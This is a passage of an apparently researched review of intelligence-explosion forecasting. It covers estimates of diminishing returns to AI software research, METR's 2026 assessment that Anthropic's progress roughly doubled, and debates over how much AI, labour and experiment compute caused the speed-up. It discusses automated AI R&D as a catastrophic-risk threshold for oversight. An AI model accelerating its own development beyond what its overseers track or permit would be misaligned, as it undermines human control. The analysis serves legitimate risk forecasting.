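The way r falls can matter more than the height of the ceiling. If the ceiling on A were 10^12 and r stayed at 1.2 until A reached it, that would take 14 months. If r fell steadily instead, A would still be only about 1/6,000 of the ceiling after ten years. Davidson and Houlden say their assumption of a steady fall could easily be very wrong in either direction. Returns might worsen early because further progress needs huge experiments, or they might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

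## Estimating diminishing returns from past progress

The examples above assumed values for r, such as 1.2 or 0.8. Forecasters estimate the real value from history by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast the research behind it grew.

The best-known study of this kind is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues. For about four decades, chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years. Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling eventually took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. GovAI notes that agriculture and drug development have also needed far more research labour to keep progress steady.

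r can be high even when research effort is rising. Over those four decades, chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled about four times, which puts r at about 5. Forethought gives a similar figure for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, based on research spending, and about 7 for computing hardware over a longer period, though both may be somewhat too high. Chip progress still did not become explosive, because better chips did not supply more chip researchers. For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues put r at about 0.32, and Epoch AI got about 0.25 when it repeated the analysis. Because r varies so much across fields, AI software needs its own estimate.

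### One growth rate divided by another

As in the hiring example, A grows at a steady rate only when L^λ and A^β grow equally fast. L^λ grows λ times as fast as L, and A^β grows β times as fast as A, so

λ × growth rate of L = β × growth rate of A

and therefore

r = λ ÷ β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of L

Tadepalli applies this to the efficiency of running AI systems. He estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year (a continuously compounded rate of 0.92) and research staff about 2.4-fold (0.86). Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives an efficiency return of 1.07, which means each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. An explosion requires each doubling to make AI slightly more than 2 times as efficient. The 95% interval for the return is 0.45 to 2.52, so a doubling of effort could make AI anywhere from 1.4 to 5.7 times as efficient.

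The calculation uses staff numbers to measure research effort, which works when people do nearly all the research, as they did in the period it covers, but is becoming less accurate. If labour uplift doubled in a year while staff grew 2.4-fold, research labour would grow about 4.7-fold. With the same efficiency growth, counting only staff would still give a ratio of 1.07, but the true ratio would be 0.59.

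### Measuring efficiency

Researchers usually measure efficiency by choosing a fixed score on a test and tracking how much computing power a system needs to reach it. They can count the computing power used to train the system or to run it. The amount needed to run it determines how many AI workers a data centre can support, but the record for training is much longer.

Measured rates of software progress vary greatly between tasks. In OpenAI's measurements, the efficiency of running image recognition systems doubled every 15 months between 2012 and 2017. Training efficiency doubled every 4 to 6 months for language translation and every 25 days for the video game Dota, though over shorter periods. Another approach is to fit one trend to many systems. A 2024 analysis of 231 language models found that the training compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. In *Estimating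 Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) consider neither approach completely satisfactory, because software progress has no single rate that holds for every task and every size of system.

Tadepalli averages four estimates, giving half the weight to *The Price of Progress* (2025), which infers running costs from the prices of open-weight models (which anyone can download). The paper tracks the price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and removes the effect of cheaper hardware. The last column shows the r he would get from each estimate alone.

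| What the estimate covers | Period | Efficiency gain a year | Weight | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running language models | 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Training language models | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Training image recognition systems | 2012–2022 | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that are the same at every scale | 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The weights are a judgement, and the answer depends on them. Without the last row, the average would give an r of about 1.26.

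Raw prices would give a much higher figure. The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. But prices also fall when hardware gets cheaper, when sellers accept lower profits, or when developers use more compute to train a model so that it is cheaper to run. Cutting running costs tenfold this way takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much training compute, which a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips may not be able to spare.

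Publications from 2026 have not narrowed the range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency at 2- to 6-fold, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about 6-fold, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold. With Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, a 2-fold gain implies an r of 0.8, a 6-fold gain 2.1, and a 60-fold gain 4.8.

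*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) suggests that progress has been slower. The compute used for leading models grew almost 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. If compute grew fivefold a year, efficiency rose about 46% a year, which would put r at only 0.44. This estimate leaves out companies' private methods, which may matter more. The study found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability.

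### Measuring research effort

Research effort, the other half of the ratio, is no easier to measure. Tadepalli measures it by the number of staff at leading AI companies since late 2022. The table shows how r changes with other measures of effort if efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year.

| Measure of research effort | Growth a year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the whole sector | 23% | 4.4 |
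| All staff at leading AI companies | 2.4-fold | 1.07 |
| Staff and experiment compute at leading AI companies | 3.2-fold | 0.80 |

Part of the difference comes from how broadly researchers define the field whose effort they count. Effort inside a new field usually starts small and grows fast, while effort in the wider area grows more slowly. Ho and Whitfill point out problems with both narrow and broad measures. Language models use residual connections, a technique inspired by work on image recognition, so counting only language research leaves out some of the effort behind them. But most image recognition research contributed nothing to language models, so including all of it would count too much. Ho and Whitfill think a measure that included universities would probably show slower growth in effort, and so a higher r.

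Bloom and colleagues faced the same problem when they considered studying the price of light. They couldn't work out which research to count, because better generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all made light cheaper, so they dropped the case.

Headcount also gives all staff equal weight. A company that doubles in size may hire mostly salespeople, or researchers less able than those it already has. Its research effort then less than doubles, so a calculation based on headcount understates r. Spending has a similar flaw, because a company that doubles its research budget may spend some of the increase on higher salaries.

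### The published estimates

These are the main estimates of r for software. The ranges are 90% or 95% intervals where the method produces them, but the ranges in the two Forethought rows are judgements.

| Source | Field | r | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Detailed record of efficiency gains and tests |
| Erdil and colleagues | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Average efficiency growth and number of authors |
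| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Average efficiency growth and number of papers |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Average efficiency growth and number of papers |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software | none given | 1–4 | Judgement based on several fields |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software after full automation | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Image recognition estimate with adjustments |
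| Tadepalli | Running AI systems | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Four efficiency estimates and company staff |

Most of the central estimates are above one, but only the interval for language models is entirely above one. The estimates are also not independent, because several use the same measurements of image recognition.

The chess estimate has the best data. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, measure how many Elo points each update adds. Erdil and colleagues convert those points into the extra computing time that would have produced the same improvement. This gives a detailed record of efficiency from 2013 to 2024, including a jump in 2020, when Stockfish began to use neural networks. They measure effort by counting the tests that developers ran on proposed changes.

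The resulting estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors are normally distributed, the true value has about a one in eight chance of being above one. Epoch AI gives this estimate more weight than its others and calls it weak evidence against an explosion. However, chess is a much narrower problem than AI research. The number of tests also reflects the computing power available to run them, so it measures more than labour.

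Other fields have far less data. The Jones equation has three unknown constants, so researchers need at least four measurements of A over time to estimate them all, and more if the data are noisy. For image recognition and language models, they have only one average growth rate, which they use to narrow a wide range of plausible values for the constants. They can't tell from one observation whether the equation fits the field. Even where there are more data, Erdil and colleagues often find that no measure of effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference.

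Eth and Davidson also make a rough estimate for algorithms in general. In the median family of algorithms, efficiency on large problems improved by about 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4, which they advise taking with "an especially large grain of salt".

### From image recognition to automated AI research

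Historical estimates come from periods when human researchers improved one kind of software while their supply of chips grew. Davidson and Houlden want the value for AI systems improving all AI software on a fixed stock of chips, so they adjust the image recognition estimate in five steps.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, for training efficiency | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
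| Fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers have no new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Researchers use up some of the easier improvements by 2030 | 1.2 |

The first adjustment depends on how many extra AI workers a more capable model is worth. Small machine learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is worth 1.7 doublings of the workforce, while studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden use 2. With the other steps kept in proportion, using 1.7 would give a final figure of about 1.0, and using 2.5 would give about 1.5.

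The fourth adjustment uses the gap between two measurements of efficiency gains in image recognition. OpenAI tracked the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, while Epoch AI used a broader method and found that it doubled every nine months. Davidson and Houlden attribute the difference to researchers finding easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, so they multiply r by 9/16. Differences in method could also explain part of the gap.

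The large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel out, so the final figure is close to the starting one. This doesn't make the starting figure more reliable, since a moderate change to any one step could move the result across the threshold.

Davidson and Houlden also estimate r without counting gains in capability. If developers find a way to halve a model's size without making it worse, they also need only half as much data to train it. Training then takes a quarter of the compute, while running the model takes half. Running efficiency may therefore improve only half as fast as training efficiency, which would lower r from 1.4 to about 0.7. Not every improvement works this way, so they reduce r only to about 1. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to allow for methods that directly reduce the compute needed to run a model, such as training a small model to imitate a larger one.

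### Progress that was not steady

Dividing the growth rates gives the right answer only if progress and effort have settled into a steady relationship. Erdil and colleagues show that the method can mislead when they haven't, particularly if λ is small.

Suppose the true r is 1.2, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, and a field's staff has grown by 20% a year for a long time. Staff growth then jumps to 2.4-fold a year. Progress speeds up only gradually, because its pace depends on the number of researchers, which takes time to build up. Over the first three years, efficiency grows by about 47% a year on average. A forecaster who divided the growth rate of efficiency by that of staff for those years would get an r of 0.45 and wrongly conclude that an explosion was impossible.

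Tadepalli's staff figures begin in late 2022, when ChatGPT's release set off a hiring boom, but three of his four efficiency estimates mostly cover the decade before. If research staff grew more slowly in that decade, dividing its progress by effort from the hiring boom would make his estimate of r too low. He acknowledges that the periods do not match.

Ho and Whitfill assume that software has improved at a constant rate, though they consider the evidence for this weak. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped up progress since 2024. If so, an average over the preceding decade understates the current pace.

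### Effort and computing power rose together

The number of AI researchers and their supply of chips both grew every year, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to progress. Ho and Whitfill illustrate the problem with figures for OpenAI since late 2022. They estimate annual growth rates of about 1.1 for training efficiency, 0.85 for staff and 1.3 for spending on compute.

If staff were responsible for all the progress, r would be 1.1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.3. If compute had two-thirds of the weight, total research effort would have grown at about 1.15 a year, and r would be about 0.96. Multiplying r by labour's weight of one-third would then give about 0.32, the value to compare with the threshold. The same history therefore supports either an explosion or a rapid fizzle, depending on how much of the progress is attributed to compute.

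More years of similar data would not improve the estimates much, because as long as staff and compute both grow at steady rates, many ways of dividing the credit for progress between them fit the record equally well.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Computing power may also have made existing ideas more valuable. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023 by training small models with and without the main innovations of those years. Most innovations cut the compute needed by less than half, and together they made training only 7.9 times as efficient.

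They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. The switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer stood out. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. If that trend continued up to the training budgets of 2023, it would have been 352 times as efficient. A better balance between model size and training data added a factor of 3.7, and innovations that help equally at every scale added a factor of only 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, which is most of the way to 22,000 on a logarithmic scale.

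On this account, much of the progress that looks like a steady stream of discoveries came from running a few of them on ever larger computers. Measured efficiency can even keep growing when nobody discovers anything. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with the same mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each piece of text. These models get about 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs trained with the same amount of computation, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so measured progress against that baseline is zero.

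Counting only the 2.6-fold gain makes r about 0.1, as in the last row of Tadepalli's table of efficiency estimates, which seems too pessimistic for a laboratory with a large, fixed stock of chips. If that laboratory had started with LSTMs at 2023 scale, switching to transformers would have given it the whole 352-fold gain. Scale-dependent gains cast doubt on the growth rate because part of the measured growth came from adding chips, but a laboratory with fixed chips wouldn't necessarily lose those gains.

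Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reason for caution. Researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more computing power every year. If that growth stopped, they might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university researchers already do to some extent.

The large figures also rely on long extrapolations. The biggest transformer tested had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), thousands of times fewer than leading models have, so a small error in the trend could greatly change the result for 2023. Gundlach and colleagues did not test improvements in training data, and their study leaves out reasoning models and other advances made since 2023. They cite one estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about as much as ten times more pretraining compute, although these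 models also cost more to run.

### What would reduce the uncertainty

Tadepalli calculates how much the uncertainty about an explosion in his simulations would shrink, on average, if he learned the exact value of one input and nothing else. Learning the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty. Learning the growth rate of research staff would remove 11%, and no other input would remove more than about 2%. Learning every input except efficiency growth would remove 24%. The 31% left after subtracting both the 45% and the 24% depends on how efficiency growth combines with the other inputs.

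When the simulations are ranked by efficiency growth, none in the slowest fifth end in an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. The central estimate of 1.07 is so close to one that lowering it by about 6% would prevent an explosion in the model. However, the 45% figure depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose, and if the model included experiments, labour's weight in research could easily matter as much as efficiency growth.

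AI companies could reduce some of this uncertainty. Outsiders mostly infer efficiency from published models and prices, but a company can directly compare its current training methods with last year's. Eth and Davidson propose that companies continuously measure their software progress and share the results with trusted third parties. These measurements could also give early warning of an intelligence explosion.

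Better records would still not separate the effects of labour and compute, because the two have historically been correlated. Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have already learned most of what they can from statistical work on existing data, and would now learn more from experiments. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets, which would break the correlation. If teams with small budgets found nearly as many improvements as teams with large ones, labour would account for most of past progress.

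Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much software progress comes from better data. An experimenter could train models with old and new algorithms on old and new data, then compare all four combinations. If data explained most of the progress, Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely. It might still happen, since AI systems can filter data, write new practice problems and help build environments for training other systems.

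Short experiments would measure λ better than β. Varying the size of a team can show within weeks how much extra researchers add, but measuring β requires following the same field through several doublings of efficiency.

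## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

The estimates of r come from years when people did nearly all AI research. They measure how much progress a given amount of effort produces, but not how much effort AI now adds. Until late 2026, outsiders had to judge AI's contribution from surveys, counts of code and a few small trials. Then Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI systems, examine its internal records.

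### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Some of the scores were for models that Anthropic had not released. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems. METR is funded by donations and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

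METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate concerns well-specified tasks that benchmarks can score, and METR is unsure how closely performance on these tasks reflects ability in the wider world.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter who redrew METR's graph gives the new rate as 29 points a year, which implies an old rate of about 15.

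Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's models are also close to the maximum score on a growing number of the benchmarks, which makes further improvement hard to measure.

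METR based its conclusion on more than the index, but most of the other evidence isn't public. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the missing items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers speed up. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain about it. Publishing all the evidence might therefore not settle the question.

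Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. The check was halfway through, and METR had not yet reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### Whether Anthropic had already reached a factor of two

Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the pace of progress as a warning sign. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic reaches the threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

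Anthropic's public risk report of August called the speed-up from AI significant but less than a doubling. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the company's production code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below a factor of two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

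METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that it already had. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either figure, so the date of crossing is weak evidence of how fast research was going.

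Estimates of the speed-up had been rising for some weeks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a speed-up factor of at least 1.5 from the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 in late September, and about 1.7 from the documentation for a Haiku model. Including the newest internal models raised the figure to 1.9. Many close followers of the subject had expected much less. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Within days of METR's publication, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved its forecasts of automated research to earlier dates.

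### From the pace of progress to labour uplift

Cotra reaches the estimate that Anthropic's labour uplift is about 10 in three steps.

The first step is to separate software progress from growth in training compute. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, so the whole acceleration must have come from software. The pace of software progress must therefore have tripled if software previously supplied half of all progress, or risen by a factor of 2.5 if it supplied two-thirds. Cotra gives both figures but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

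The second step is to square the software multiplier, assuming that the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour. This gives an uplift of 4 to 9.

The third step raises the figure to about 10 because ideas have become harder to find. This adjustment is rough and could be far too small or too large. Suppose software efficiency normally triples every year, ordinary growth in staff and chips is just enough to sustain that pace, and AI then doubles it. The table shows the labour uplift needed to maintain the doubled pace, leaving out the parallel-work penalty.

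| Time at the doubled pace | Uplift needed if r is 1 | Uplift needed if r is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| 3 months | 7 | 5 |
| 6 months | 12 | 7 |
| 12 months | 36 | 12 |

After six months, software is 1.7 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. With r at 1, each further percentage gain is also 1.7 times as hard. Because the pace of progress rises only with the square root of labour, researchers need three times the uplift to maintain it. If AI had tripled the pace of software progress instead of doubling it, the required uplift would rise from 9 to 81 over the same six months. An uplift of 10 is most plausible if AI's contribution is recent, if software progress has doubled rather than tripled, or if ideas are not getting harder to find very quickly.

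An uplift of 10, or the 12 that Anthropic's staff report, can't come mainly from work that AI does alone. If the 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D that AI completes with only high-level supervision took no time, the uplift in the task model would be 1.35 with σ at zero and 1.8 with σ at 0.5. To reach 10, people would also have to do the other three-quarters roughly five to seven times as fast with AI's help.

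METR's interviews are consistent with AI serving mostly as an assistant. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls the figure substantially uncertain. Lifland and colleagues convert this into an AI-driven multiplier of about 1.7 on all progress. METR also thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. Its reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are redacted, so critics have had to rely on the public numbers.

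One rival explanation is that Anthropic was late to make a change that had already sped up OpenAI's progress. OpenAI began training reasoning models on a large scale in 2024. Epoch AI had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models. After METR's assessment came out, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) pointed out that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year, and the slope of their trend roughly doubled only in late 2025.

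OpenAI and Anthropic each had one doubling, about a year apart, with roughly steady progress before and after. Nobody credited OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, which were not good enough in 2024 to have caused it. Nostalgebraist therefore questions crediting them with Anthropic's doubling.

I find no answer to this in the index itself.

A delayed gain from reasoning training and a gain from AI assistance would both make scores rise faster from late 2025, but the two should look different in 2027. With a better training method, scores should rise at a new steady rate, as seems to have happened at OpenAI, whereas AI assistance should help more as the models improve, so scores should keep speeding up. One year of noisy scores is not enough to tell the two apart.

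The shape of the trend line is also uncertain. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of improvement before and after. The unreleased models rule that out, because they continue to improve quickly after the jump. But dprkay found that a jump plus a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data quite well. In that case, AI may still be speeding up research, but by less than the headline figure.

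### The objection from experiment compute

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that AI made Anthropic's researchers faster. But he argues that researchers who produce more ideas need more computing power to test them, which gave Anthropic a strong incentive to expand its experiment compute in step with the uplift. After accounting for this, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

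METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute the objection, since a company can run many more experiments without making its final training runs grow any faster. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, though he says the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The next table applies that formula to a laboratory whose software progress is 2.5 times as fast as before, the lower of Cotra's two figures. The calculation treats labour and experiment compute as the only causes and measures each one's share of the speedup in doublings.

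| Experiment compute compared with its old trend | Labour uplift needed | Labour's share of the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| On trend | 5.3 | 100% |
| 1.5 times | 3.8 | 80% |
| 2 times | 3.0 | 66% |
| 2.5 times | 2.5 | 55% |

In the last row, compute has grown in proportion to the uplift, and labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration. If a fifth of the acceleration came from unrelated causes, as METR guesses, labour's share would fall to 44%.

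METR's 80% could still hold if experiment compute stayed close to its old trend. In the table, experiment compute can be at most 1.5 times the trend, and less if anything else contributed. This is possible because AI models can improve within months, while new data centres take much longer to build. However, a company can also increase experiment compute by moving chips from other uses. Anthropic knows how much its experiment compute grew but has not published the figure.

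The 80% figure could also be correct under a different meaning of "due to AI". If Anthropic expanded its experiments only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra experiments, so both count as due to AI. This is a fair way to describe the past year, but it is the wrong way to predict a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips is fixed and the gain from extra experiments is therefore unavailable.

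Tadepalli's objection therefore weakens Davidson's inference that METR's result rules out the strictest views about compute bottlenecks. If experiment compute did grow faster, the doubling is much weaker evidence of what labour can do without more chips. Tadepalli concludes that the result supports regulations that restrict R&D compute.

### What researchers report and what trials find

Asking researchers how much AI helps them would be more direct than inferring it, but people are poor judges of this. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. Models have improved enormously since then, and inexperience with the tools explains part of the slowdown, so the trial doesn't show how useful AI is today. But it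 is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Both can be true, because faster work encourages people to take on tasks that were not worth doing before. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027. They reported a clear gain for March 2025, although the developers in METR's trial were working more slowly with AI at about that time.

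Anthropic has relied on staff surveys in its risk reports. METR (2026) reviewed the February report and found that its survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the company's conclusion that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but mainly because of other evidence.

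Later in the year, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Greenblatt, points out that this figure would have to apply to everything the employees do, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt considers this very unlikely and guesses that the true figure was about 1.55 times.

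Trials can replace these guesses, but control groups are getting harder to find because few researchers now want to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing one model with another. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

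Everyone worked on the same task, so people could not inflate the result by using AI for extra work of little value. But the trial was only a pilot, and the task suits AI unusually well because anyone can immediately check whether a script has become faster. The trial also measured only the uplift from one model to the next. The uplift over working without AI would be 1.8 multiplied by the uplift from Opus 4.6, which the trial did not measure.

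### What a rise in code output implies

Anthropic's records also provide a measure that doesn't depend on opinion. Its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which published the figure, says it "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, works out what the increase would imply if the new code were as good as the old.

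If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and code and other work combine in the Cobb-Douglas form, then producing 8 times as much code with no help on other work gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. The uplift depends surprisingly little on how easily code can replace other work, as the table shows for three values of σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two.

| σ | How much faster people code | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
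|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

When σ is low, extra code is not very useful, so researchers move to other work. They would still produce 8 times the code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would also free a great deal of their time. When σ is high, they spend most of their time coding, so a modest speed-up is enough to explain the output. A lower σ therefore implies faster coding but makes extra code less useful, and these two effects nearly cancel. In this model, σ cannot be zero, because code output could then have at most doubled. Kwa thinks people probably code less than 23 times as fast as before, which would put σ above 0.5.

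The weak point is the assumption about quality. In METR's trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times as wordy (the middle of that range), the real increase in output is 4.4-fold and the uplift is 2.1. Much of the code may also be barely useful. A colleague of Kwa's suggested that the real increase might be only about 2.5-fold, which gives an uplift of 1.6. Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the rise in output from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times by spring, because AI was already writing most of the code. His central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

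These are the main estimates for 2026:

| Estimate | Period | Labour uplift | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | First half of 2026 | 1.55 | Judgement |
| Kwa | Second quarter | 2.5 | Code output |
| Anthropic's staff | Around the same time | 4 | Self-report |
| Cotra | Autumn | 10 | Pace of progress |
| Anthropic's staff | Autumn | 12 | Informal self-report |

If Kwa and Cotra are both right, uplift rose fourfold in about five months. Better models could explain some of this, and Kwa counts only help with coding. But Tadepalli's objection would explain it too. If experiment compute grew in step with labour, an uplift of 2.5 to 3 could have sped up software progress as much as METR's result requires, at least before ideas became harder to find. The code figures therefore give some independent support to the view that extra experiments caused part of the speed-up.

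### Naam's case against a runaway loop

In September, five weeks before METR's assessment, the writer Ramez Naam published the year's fullest sceptical case, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). He agrees that AI already helps to improve AI and expects progress to be very fast by the standards of other technologies, but he claims that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that each further gain takes exponentially more resources, that better AI may be needed just to maintain the present pace, and that the data show no sign of runaway acceleration.

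METR's result bears most directly on the last of these. Progress on benchmarks has probably accelerated a good deal at one leading company, and Naam could not have seen this in September because the clearest evidence came from unreleased models. This acceleration is still far from a runaway process, and the estimate of 1.4 with all developers included is closer to his view. His point about benchmarks still holds, since METR measured only well-specified tasks. His point about resources is stronger if Tadepalli is right about experiment compute. Cotra relies on the same diminishing returns when she concludes that uplift must keep rising just to maintain the new pace.

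The new figures also allow a rough check on the loop's strength. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, with r at 1, each point on the capabilities index must raise research effort by about 15% for progress to keep accelerating. This check assumes that Anthropic's index uses comparable points and rose by 29 of them in a year, while labour uplift rose from 1.6 (the value Kwa's method gives for late 2025) to Cotra's 10. If research effort rises with the square root of labour, it would have grown 2.5-fold, or about 3% per point. The loop would then have about a fifth of the strength it needs, which agrees with the lower end of Naam's range.

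That is an average over the year, and the recent figure looks higher. Starting from Kwa's 2.5 in the spring, the same calculation gives about 6% a point, or nearly two-fifths of the required strength. With r at 2, it would be about three-quarters. All of this assumes Cotra's 10 is correct, and a lower uplift would mean a weaker loop. On these numbers, AI could double the pace of progress at Anthropic while the loop was still too weak to keep accelerating without more people and chips. However, the shortfall was shrinking quickly.

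## Models that add chips, investment and the wider economy

The explosion conditions described so far mostly assume a fixed stock of chips. This becomes unrealistic over several years, because AI can help design and make better chips and earn the money to buy more. Models that include these effects have to describe the economy as well as AI research.

Davidson (2023) built the model that much of this work extends in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He used it to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the world's cognitive work, weighted by its economic value in 2020, to being able to do all of it. At the time, AI could do less than 1%.

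In the model, AI's ability depends on the effective compute of the largest training run:

effective compute = software level × computing power per dollar × dollars spent on the run

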